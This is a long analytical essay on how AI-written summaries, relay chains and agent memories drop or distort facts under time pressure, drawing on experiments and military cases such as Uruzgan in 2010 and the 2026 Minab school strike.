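By this definition, the experiments with gauges, engine fires and the nuclear device all concern automation bias, since the evidence was in view. An omission from a summary falls under the triage trap. The distinction is less clear when the source is one click away but the reader has only two minutes. Talbert allows for this by describing alternatives that are present "only nominally" because nobody has time to look at them.

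The article's evidence is thin. Its best example is a single anecdote from a training exercise in which an AI system searched a hotel's surveillance footage for members of the opposing team. A man left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered. The system gave that camera a low priority and ranked others higher where it had more confident matches. A later sensor reading suggested that he had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognized him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the filter only because the footage still existed and the sensor reading had come from outside the system. Nobody counted how often the same system found people whom a tired analyst would have missed.

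The obvious reply to that missing comparison is that crews also miss options when nothing is filtered. Without the new display, the TADMUS crews had their data in front of them but picked out fewer of the critical contacts early. The students without an aid got more of the ordinary events wrong. A commander who receives all forty messages but has time for only fifteen will also miss targets and warnings, and which ones may depend only on the order in which the messages arrived. Talbert partly agrees, writing that AI can sharpen judgment by compressing complexity and that in missile defense machines may have to act faster than people can.

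Removing the filter would not give commanders their options back, as the reply says, but the Navy's results don't support deleting information, because the display that helped was designed to keep it. Even that display ranked the aircraft and ships in a priority list, and the officers who tested it asked for a longer list and the power to override the ranking. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Manes and colleagues, 2004) describes a later naval experiment in which an algorithm dimmed the symbols of less threatening aircraft instead of erasing them, so an officer who doubted the algorithm could still see and follow those aircraft.

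A 150-word summary either includes something from a message or omits it entirely, with no equivalent of dimming. An officer who stops after reading fifteen of forty messages also misses facts, perhaps more than someone who reads the summary, but knows that twenty-five messages are unread and can ask someone else to read them.

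## What summaries gain and what checking loses under a deadline

A fair test compares a summary with what its reader could learn from the source in the same few minutes. Few experiments do this, and the closest military one favored the software.

### Thirty minutes and fifty articles

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers half an hour to answer a commander's questions about the April 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. The soldiers were aged 20 to 33 and were studying intelligence. They worked from 50 news articles, some in Russian, Arabic or Persian. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and a third were decoys that contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas" but were unrelated to the attack.

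Fourteen of the soldiers had AI software that answered questions in plain language, cut each article to between a third and a half of its length, and tagged names, places and dates. The other fifteen had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary. In the first 25 minutes, the soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average and those without it scored 11.5. In the last five minutes, all the soldiers rated how likely various claims about the attack were. The ratings of the soldiers with AI differed from experts' ratings by about a fifth less than the ratings of those without it.

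The gain was clearest for questions with a short factual answer, such as a number or the name of one side in the war. For questions that required weighing arguments, the difference could have been due to chance. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tools help less as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. That may be true, but they first grouped the questions by how clear the gain was and then looked for what each group had in common. Two of the three sets of questions without a clear gain also came late in the session, when soldiers with and without AI were running out of time. On those two sets, the soldiers with AI still scored about 70% higher, a difference that could be real but not statistically significant with so few people.

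The soldiers had all three tools at once, so the experiment can't show how much the summaries contributed. They rated the summaries highest, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the search and 3.1 for the tags. Seven experienced analysts set the standard for a correct answer. They worked without the AI tools or a time limit, and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. A soldier who found something the analysts had missed would have received no credit for it. One of the four authors worked for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, although the article declares no conflict of interest.

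The AI search also failed on two trick questions. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the correct answer was "none." The researchers explain that the search answered wrongly because it always finds some passage that could fit the question. If an officer asked such a tool for tonight's load limit on one bridge and no message contained it, the tool might return the limit for another.

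The German soldiers all had the same half hour, so their results don't show whether the tools would also have helped people with more time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. Some people had a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all.

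With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The groups assessed their own thinking similarly, so people probably couldn't have told which way of working suited them. The reversal suggests that a duty officer with a quiet half hour should read the messages before opening the summary, although writing a civic essay is very different from making a decision about a convoy.

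### How short is too short

The US government measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy in 1998, long before language models wrote summaries. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes the test, in which 51 professional analysts worked with newspaper articles of 300 to 2,700 words. In one task, 21 of them used the full article, its first tenth, or a summary by one of the competing programs to judge whether the article was relevant to a given topic. Most of these programs copied passages from the source.

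The accuracy score in the table combines how many relevant articles the analysts found with how often they were right when they called an article relevant. A perfect score is 1. The last column is calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect decisions.

| Text shown | Seconds per decision | Accuracy score | Relevant articles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 59 | 0.67 | 41% |
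| Summary with no length limit | 33 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Summary limited to 10% of the article | 20 | 0.53 | 56% |
| First 10% of the article | 23 | 0.42 | 69% |

The summaries without a length limit nearly halved decision time, and the small loss of accuracy could have been due to chance. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000) calls the effectiveness of summaries for this kind of task definitively established. The 10% summaries reduced decision time further, but their loss of accuracy was too large to be due to chance.

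Nearly all of that loss came from analysts rejecting relevant articles. They wrongly accepted an irrelevant article in only 5 to 8% of decisions, whatever they read. Shorter summaries often left out the passage that would have shown an article's relevance, but they seldom made an article look more relevant than it was. The summarizing programs also knew the topic in advance, an advantage that a program condensing a night's messages may not have.

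A summary's usefulness also depends on what the reader has to find out. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023), people with summaries answered questions about a text in 61 to 62% less time than people with the full text, but less accurately. When they had to classify texts or judge how similar two texts were, they were both faster and more accurate with summaries. A summary can evidently convey what a text is about while leaving out a particular detail, such as a load limit.

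### A runway closure in ten pages of notices

People working from full sources also make mistakes. On July 7, 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 approaching San Francisco nearly landed on a taxiway, one of the paved lanes that lead to the runways, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The left of two parallel runways was closed, and the crew had clearance to land on the right one. According to KQED's *NTSB Faults Air Canada Pilots for Last Year's Near Disaster at SFO*, the pilots mistook the lit right runway for the closed left one, so they lined up with the taxiway to the right of both.

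The crew's briefing included the closure notice, which the Flight Safety Foundation lists among the information the pilots reviewed before the flight. *NTSB Report on Air Canada 759 Taxiway Incident at SFO* (Trescott, 2018) reports that they did not recall reading it in their ten pages of notices, although the word "NEW" preceded it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the crew were unaware of the closure because they had not reviewed the notices effectively. AIN's *Pilot Error Deemed Likely Cause of Near Disaster at SFO* (2018) gives this as the probable cause. The investigators also cited fatigue, the pilots' failure to tune the instrument landing system as a backup, and the airline's ineffective presentation of the notices, so a clearer briefing alone might not have prevented the error.

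The ten pages included the decisive fact, the closure, but the crew still flew the approach without it. A summary that put the closure in its first line would have given them a much better chance. Leaving the closure out of the summary would have made this crew no worse informed, but it would have harmed any crew careful enough to find the notice on its own.

Research on such notices concentrates on interpreting them correctly, and both *Knots* and *NOTAM-Evolve* (2025) use language models for this. Interpretation matters because a misread notice can't be ranked properly, but the San Francisco crew mainly needed the closure to stand out. Tools that rank notices could have made it stand out if they had put it near the top.

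### Hurried readers and machine advice

Checking is the obvious protection against a summary's errors, but it takes time. Several experiments have measured whether people follow a machine's recommendations more readily under time pressure, but their percentages don't apply directly to summaries.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the participants had a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien. Some saw the AI's advice at once, and others only after giving their own answer.

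| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy with advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Flawed advice followed, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Flawed advice followed, own answer first | 36% | 44% |

The timer made people follow flawed advice more often when they saw the advice first. It also made the advice more valuable, because accuracy fell by 15 points without the AI and by only 3 points with it. Relying on the AI under the timer was sensible for people who wanted a good average score, but a good average is not enough for someone who faces a rare error with very serious consequences.

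An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant increase. Each person alternated between working with and without a timer, and after working with the timer, they stayed fast when it was removed. If officers behave the same way, a busy hour could reduce checking for the rest of the shift.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite effect. Their participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer for the final decision. Perhaps hurried people stay with whichever answer came first, the AI's in one experiment and their own in the other. The aliens experiment supports this only partly, because flawed advice gained a little influence even when people had answered first. If this explanation is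 right, the order matters for summaries too. An officer who has read nothing else starts from the summary, while one who has followed the radio all evening may ignore a summary that corrects an earlier impression.

Experts are affected as well, though perhaps less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert abandoned a correct initial estimate for a wrong one from the AI. A time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied more on the AI overall. The AI still improved their average performance. More experienced pathologists depended on it less.

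Whether extra reliance does harm depends on how reliable the aid is. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that people in a simulated drone search for targets depended more on an automated aid when they were hurried. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people planning missile strikes also used the automation more often under pressure, but showed no significant change in how they solved the problem. A further trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, was registered in August 2026 but had not begun when its entry was last updated in September.

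### Who opens the source

Many people don't check the source even when they have a link to it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found in a user study that people rarely looked at the references chatbots attached to their answers, though satisfaction was high. ChatGPT's users looked most often, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%.

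*The Decision to Verify* (2026) is more encouraging, finding that only 13% of participants consulted no source during six questions, although it counted asking the chatbot a follow-up as consulting a source. But participants differed sharply in how often they checked web pages that the AI had not supplied, with 82 doing so on all six questions and 63 on none. Swaroop and colleagues similarly found that people who followed flawed advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. An average rate of checking may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a particular officer on duty will check.

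Readers who become more suspicious don't necessarily act on their suspicion. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that marks unsupported claims in a chatbot's answer and shows claims from the source that the answer omits. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of the model's text when they edited it. The paper attributes this to limited time and the mental effort of rewriting.

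In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25. A display that showed more about the automation improved their accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

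### Cross, detour or check

Not checking can also be the right choice. Suppose that the duty officer can radio the engineers before sending the convoy over the bridge, and that the delay costs 0.4 times as much as a detour. With the cost of a detour set at 1, a collapse costs 100. Assume for now that the engineers always know about a hazard, and that crossing a bridge with an unreported hazard brings it down. If q is the chance of a hazard after the officer has read a summary that mentions none, the average costs are:

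- crossing: 100q
- detouring: 1
- checking: 0.4 + q, because the officer pays for the call and also for a detour if there is a hazard.

In the earlier calculation, q was 2.2% if summaries mention 80% of hazards and 0.1% if they mention 99%.

| Chance of a hazard | Cross | Detour | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2.2 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 |

At a risk of 2.2%, checking is clearly best. An officer who believes the risk is 0.1% will neither check nor detour, since the expected loss from crossing looks like a quarter of that from a radio call. If the risk is really 2.2%, crossing unchecked has about five times the expected loss of checking. Over the 920 evenings in the earlier example, checking every time would give an expected loss of 388, less than half that of detouring.

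Checking is better than crossing once q exceeds about 0.4%. If the chance of a hazard was 10% beforehand, the officer should call unless the summaries mention more than about 96% of hazards. When a detour was the only alternative, 91% was enough to justify crossing. When a quick check is possible, summaries therefore have to be more complete before anyone should rely on a summary that mentions no hazard.

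Checking is also worthwhile only if it finds enough of the hazards. Suppose the officer can't reach the engineers and skims the forty messages instead, with the same loss of 0.4. At a risk of 2.2%, if the skim finds 90% of hazards, the expected loss is about 0.64 and checking is still the best choice. If it finds only 70%, the expected loss rises to about 1.07, and the officer would do better to detour without looking. The break-even point is about 73%. A hurried skim could easily fall below that, since the San Francisco crew had ten pages and missed a notice marked "NEW."

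Delay can rule out checking altogether. Suppose again that the check always works and the loss from the detour stays at 1, but the loss from checking rises, perhaps because the engineers are slow to answer.

| Cost of checking | Checking is best if the chance of a hazard is |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | between 0.1% and 90% |
| 0.4 | between 0.4% and 60% |
| 0.8 | between 0.8% and 20% |
| 0.95 | between 1% and 5% |
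| 0.99 or more | never |

An officer who puts the risk at 2.2% should keep checking until the cost of checking reaches about 0.98 and then detour, while one who puts it at 0.5% should stop checking at about 0.5 and then cross. As the check becomes slower, the decision depends more on the officer's estimate of the summary's reliability, and the officer has no good way to make that estimate.

The deadline often makes the detour more harmful too, for example when troops across the river are waiting for the convoy. If every minute of delay does six times as much harm as before, the expected loss is 6 for a detour, about 2.5 for a radio call, and still 2.2 for crossing at a risk of 2.2%. An officer who knows the risk exactly should then cross without calling, and the bridge will collapse on about one such evening in 46.

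## How errors build up when summaries are passed on

So far the duty officer has read a summary written directly from the forty messages, but many reports are condensed several times before they reach the reader. A battalion condenses its patrols' messages for the brigade, the brigade condenses the battalion's report for the division, and software may write any of these versions. Each person or program that shortens a report before passing it on is a relay. A relay usually has only the version it receives, so once one relay drops the bridge's load limit, nobody further along can restore it without going back to the source.

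### The chance that a fact survives

Suppose each relay keeps the load limit with probability r, independently of the other relays. The probability that the limit survives k relays is then rᵏ.

| Chance that each relay keeps the fact | After 1 relay | After 2 relays | After 4 relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 24% |

In the earlier calculation, a summary that mentioned no hazards justified crossing only if at least 91% of hazards reached the officer. With four relays in a row, each would have to pass on about 98% of the hazards it received to meet that threshold.

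Real chains depart from this formula because r differs between facts. Relays tend to keep the same kinds of facts, so a fact prominent enough to get past the first relay will probably get past the next, while a caveat may be dropped at any relay. Suppose that half the facts in a report are headlines that every relay keeps, and half are caveats that each relay keeps 80% of the time. The first relay keeps 90% of the facts overall, so the formula predicts that 66% survive four relays. The true figure is 70%, but all the headlines survive and only 41% of the caveats do.

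In the company filings that Lee and colleagues studied, caveats and other context survived summarizing only about 30% as often as other content. If a second round of summarizing were equally selective, context would shrink from 9% of the first summary to less than 3% of the second. Lee and colleagues warn that such losses may recur at each step of an automated process, but they measured only one step.

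### Conclusions that travel without their doubts

In *Organizations* (1958), the political scientist James March and the economist Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when people in an organization draw conclusions from evidence and pass on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The recipient can no longer judge the evidence and has to decide how far to trust the sender. The practice saves a great deal of work, because an organization would get little done if everyone reread everything.

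An engineer might write that a pier is cracked and the bridge will probably hold 40 tonnes, but that nobody can be sure before daylight. The battalion reports a 40-tonne limit, the brigade reports that the bridge is usable with restrictions, and the division reads that the bridge is open. Each version is a fair summary of the one before it. Reports changed in a similar way before the 2010 American air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan.

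The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch, and engineers spent part of the flight estimating the damage. The title of one of their slides suggested that the test data were conservative, which a reader could take as a margin of safety. The slide's last lines gave the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches and the test pieces' volume as 3, so the tests covered only impacts by objects about 640 times smaller.

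After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch in January 2003, engineers expected heat damage and could not establish whether the wing's structure would hold. Managers concluded that the strike would only require repairs after landing. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the analysis lost explanations and supporting information as it passed from engineers to senior managers. The board thought that a senior manager could easily read the engineers' briefing slide without realizing that it described a threat to the crew's lives.

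A better slide might not have saved the crew. The board also criticized managers for turning down requests for pictures of the wing, and some of them already believed that foam was harmless. The slide did contain the decisive comparison, but readers can overlook or discount a caveat that is on the page, and a later summary based on the title will omit it.

### People who shorten each other's summaries

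Reports usually get shorter as they move up an organization, so a fact may be lost because of the length limit rather than because the report was repeatedly rewritten. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) separated these two causes. Online workers shortened 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64, with each worker seeing only the previous worker's version. Other workers shortened the original abstracts directly to the same five lengths.

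Chaining did the most harm to the abstract's conclusion. At a given length, chained summaries gave the conclusion correctly less often than direct ones. The gap was about 25 percentage points according to the article's introduction, but more than 15 points according to its results section. Conclusions made up 4% of the facts that survived intact in the shortest chained summaries and 13% in the shortest direct ones. Details about participants made up 29% and 14%, respectively.

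This result doesn't fit well with the idea that headlines survive while caveats disappear. A possible explanation, suggested by one of the abstracts, is that dropping a caveat can reverse a conclusion that depends on it. The abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die, but that the relationship reversed once the researchers adjusted for factors such as smoking. By the end of one chain, the summary contradicted the study's conclusion.

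Wording also lasted better than meaning. The longer a key phrase had survived, the more likely it was to survive the next step, whereas facts became less likely to survive with each step. The final summary in a chain could therefore contain the words "load limit" but attach them to the wrong bridge.

Passing summaries along a chain can sometimes help. Workers who started from the best of the eight versions written at the previous step kept most kinds of fact at least as well as people who had the original, but did worse on the conclusion. A clear text of 500 characters may simply be easier to summarize than 2,000 characters of jargon. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues identified the best version by comparing it with the original, which nobody further down a real chain can do. Workers who knew the subject lost fewer facts than others when they summarized the original abstract, but not reliably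 fewer when they summarized someone else's summary. An organization with only one expert to spare should probably have that person write the first summary.

People who retell a story in their own words also add to it. Melumad, Meyer and Kim (2021) ran 10 experiments with 11,000 participants, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News*. As news passed from person to person, opinions replaced facts and the tone became more negative, even when the original story was positive. The effect was stronger in people who thought they knew more than their audience. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) stresses that people distort news this way even when they mean to help. These participants were retelling news to other consumers, and an officer who fills in a fixed report format has less room for opinion. A chain with this tendency would also exaggerate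 a hazard, which could cause a detour, whereas the hazard disappeared from the engineers' reports described above.

### Machines that rewrite their own output

Replacing the people with language models may reduce the loss. Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, built 700 chains in which people, models or both wrote summaries of 50 to 60 words. Meaning declined sharply over five human summaries, and chains of five model summaries preserved it better. The length limit stayed the same throughout, so after the first summary the models could mostly rephrase without cutting anything. Preserving meaning is harder in a command chain that shortens the text at every level. The study also scored the summaries with automatic similarity measures, which can miss a changed number.

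When models translate or rephrase the same text many times, how much it changes depends heavily on the conditions. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. On news articles, factual accuracy declined four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. One story was originally about a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead, and after 50 the bus was receiving compensation. When the chain mixed several languages and models, by the tenth round the original supported only 5 to 8% of the text's statements.

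Mohamed and colleagues found that at a temperature near zero (almost no randomness), the accuracy of text translated through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. If each round had carried the same chance of loss, accuracy would have kept falling. Text that has been through the model once may already be in the form the model tends to produce, so another pass changes little. The study used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and ran 100 rounds, which few reports go through.

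Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested stronger models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and computer code. A model made an edit, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense, and was then told to reverse it. A perfect model would have returned the original document. The researchers ran ten such pairs, 20 edits in all, and measured how much of the original remained. The last column shows how much would have remained if every pair had lost the same share as the first.

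| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |

These three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the 19 models tested lost half. The loss slowed over time, possibly because the most vulnerable content was lost first. Reusing the same edits may also explain some of the slowing, since most documents had fewer than ten pairs of them.

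Individual documents mostly stayed intact until one pair of edits destroyed a large part of them, even though the average scores fell steadily. Drops of at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. After 20 edits, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such drop. A good score early in a chain is therefore weak evidence of the final score. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

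Weaker models mainly omitted content, while the leading models mainly kept it but distorted it. This is only partly an improvement for the officer, who may ask about a missing load limit but has no reason to ask about a wrong one. Results were also worse for longer documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of 1,000-token documents and 59.9% of 10,000-token documents.

Laban and colleagues tested editing, where the model is supposed to keep everything, so their percentages don't measure how much summaries lose. Models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o preserved only 14.7% after 20 edits, while the version of GPT-5.4 released 16 months later preserved 71.5%.

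### Notes that replace the record

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, often keep notes and rewrite them as they work. An agent keeping a running summary of a night's messages would do the same. Each new version then replaces the last, so the agent passes on information from its own earlier summaries.

A single rewrite can erase almost all of an agent's accumulated notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. At the next step, the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and the agent's accuracy on its tasks fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no notes. This is one striking case, and the paper doesn't report how often such collapses happen.

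Notes can also get worse without collapsing. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 first solved 19 visual puzzles without notes. It then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its notes after each. After ten rounds of this, it could solve only ten of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from the repeated updating and not from the solutions themselves.

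The researchers found that one cause was that the rewritten lessons had lost the conditions under which they applied. Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own notes for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 peaked at 80% and ended at 68%, compared with 78% without notes. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 58% to 48% but still did better than the 40% it managed without notes. Puzzles differ greatly from radio messages, but a running summary has the same weakness if the software updates it from its previous version without rereading the messages.

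Rewriting seems especially likely to distort an event's status. *Memory Is a Derivation (2026)* tracks errors in when an event happened and in whether it is planned, uncertain or done, and finds that both increase substantially with each round of rewriting. In one case, a woman's plan to set up an academy became a statement that she was already building it. The hospital call summaries that prematurely listed drugs as given contained the same kind of error after a single step.

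When a rewritten summary loses a fact, the reader's response depends on what the summary still contains. *Your Agents Are Aging Too (2026)* compares two kinds of memory that both lost a user's favorite cosmetics brand. One kept no trace of the brand, and the model that consulted it declined to answer. The other lost 86 notes in a single update and later gained notes about rival brands, so the model confidently named a rival.

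Dividing work among several agents creates relays too, because the agent that answers may see only what the others report back. *Lost in Delegation (2026)* finds that, in most cases, agents answered search questions less accurately when they delegated the questions to other agents with the same tools. On questions about GDP, accuracy fell by as much as 54 percentage points. However, some models answered more accurately when they delegated. Loss of detail in the reports is only one possible reason for the drops in accuracy.

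### One report that looks like three

A chain of summaries can also branch. Suppose someone reports in an afternoon message that the bridge is sound, and the brigade, the engineers' headquarters and an allied unit each mention this in their own summaries. The officer receives three reports that agree, but they contain no more evidence than one because they all come from the same message.

The difference can be large enough to reverse the decision. Suppose again that the chance of a hazard is 10% before any report arrives, and that a report about the bridge is right 90% of the time. One report that the bridge is sound lowers the chance of a hazard to 1.2%. Three independent reports would lower it to about 0.015%. The officer in the earlier example should radio the engineers if the chance is above about 0.4%, so an officer who counts one report three times will cross without calling.

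Relays make readers likely to mistake one report for several because they drop provenance, the record of where a statement came from. "An afternoon patrol reports the bridge sound" becomes "the bridge is sound," and a reader who sees this in three summaries can no longer tell that all three repeat the same report. Rewording makes the mistake more likely because the summaries then look like separate observations rather than copies. Even two programs that summarize the same messages separately are not fully independent, since they may share errors.

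### Corrections that arrive too late

Relays also take time, and the situation can change in the meantime. Four relays that each take half an hour delay a report by two hours. If the state of the bridge changes at a constant average rate of once every ten hours, the chance that the report still holds after that delay is e⁻⁰·², or 82%, even if every relay is accurate.

New information helps only if it reaches the people who have already decided. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, studied this with invented decisions and news items. In one example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the power company announces emergency work at a substation. The notice mentions neither the restaurant nor its district, but the substation supplies both, so the restaurant will have no electricity.

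Let π be the share of decisions that should change because of later news, and ρ the share of those that the news reaches in time. If the decision maker always reacts correctly to what arrives, the share of correct decisions is

1 − π(1 − ρ).

With no system for forwarding news, the share of relevant news delivered (ρ) is zero, and every decision that should change stays wrong, however good the initial information was. In one test, half the decisions should have changed. A system that compared each news item with the text of the decisions delivered 62% of the relevant news, enough for 81% of decisions to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 79% right.

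Text matching failed mainly when the news used different words. It found every news item that named the chosen option or something mentioned in the decision's own text, but only 37.5% of those that used another name for the same place and 12.5% of those that concerned something further back, such as the substation. It could similarly fail to link an engineer's message about "the east pier" to a summary that mentions only "crossing 3."

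Merimi and colleagues got better results when a model wrote down, at the time of the decision, which events would overturn it. With this method, 92% of the important news got through. Forwarding everything would have let all of it through, but the weaker models then abandoned many decisions that were still right, often because they overlooked when a change would take effect. Once the decisive news arrived, the models changed their decision in 91 to 100% of cases. Human officers may be slower to do so, particularly when a convoy is already moving.

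A summary that has gone through several relays is even harder to correct. The engineers may know who received their message but not who received the brigade's summary of it. If they send the new load limit down the same chain, each relay can omit it as easily as any other fact. If each of four relays passes it on 90% of the time, it reaches the end of the chain only 66% of the time.

If a correction does arrive, the false confirmation described above may outweigh it. Suppose the officer has three reports that the bridge is sound and then receives one that it is not, each right 90% of the time. If the officer treats all four as independent, the chance of a hazard comes to about 0.14%, and the officer sends the convoy across without calling the engineers. If the first three share one origin, the chance is 10%.

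## Three military cases of lost or altered facts

Outsiders can seldom compare the contents of a military source with what the commander heard. They can partly do so in three American cases: an air strike in Afghanistan in 2010, a missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, and a plan to board a Chinese cargo ship that spring. The evidence is best for the oldest case, which involved no AI. Most of the public information about the other two comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

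### Uruzgan, February 2010

On February 21, 2010, American Special Forces and Afghan troops were operating in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, while three vehicles drove on a road about seven miles away. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, including students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock and people with medical appointments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. American helicopters fired on the vehicles, killing up to 23 people and wounding 12.

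The source in this chain was live video from a Predator drone. The drone's crew, at an air base in Nevada, followed the vehicles for three and a half hours and reported to the ground commander, who could not see the vehicles. Two command posts were responsible for analyzing the crew's information and advising the commander.

Before the attack, observers spotted two children near the vehicles. But the crew led the commander to believe that the vehicles contained only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. The official summary, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), states that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. The commander therefore received an account that omitted the children and distorted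 an unclear scene by making it sound certain.

Other evidence seemed to support the crew. Intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack, and the commander took the vehicles for reinforcements trying to outflank his troops. The investigation also found that he did not clearly understand where the vehicles were or which way they were heading, so the presence of children was only one of several facts he lacked.

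The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly colored clothing, a sign that women and children were present. This suggests that a clear report of two children might well have prevented the attack.

The commander let the situation develop for several hours, but "the time bought by that patience was wasted," according to the investigation, because the crew reported inaccurately and the command posts failed to analyze the situation properly. More time does little to help someone who can't see the source and keeps receiving the same wrong account of it.

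The command posts also took nearly 12 hours to report evidence of civilian casualties while they tried to confirm it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*.

Army Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, criticized the command posts as well as the drone crew. Based on his findings, the top commander in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers. The US Air Force (2010), whose crew had flown the drone, described failures of communication and decision-making across air and ground units. The Air Force had an interest in sharing the blame, but McHale's criticism of the command posts supports its description.

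### Minab, February 28, 2026

On the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

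The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In 2019 an American intelligence analyst flagged the changes in a digital tool.

That tool had no link to the database the US military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine complained in a 2026 letter that the military kept revalidating the school as a target despite the analyst's concerns. Officers at Central Command worked out the strike coordinates from outdated data, according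 to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

A faithful summary of the database entry would have described a military site, and it could have scored 100% on both faithfulness and coverage, because the information about the school was in another system. Whether the school counts as an omission depends on whether "the source" means that one entry or everything American intelligence had recorded. The bridge example would be equivalent if the engineers had written the new load limit in a logbook that never reached the software or the officer.

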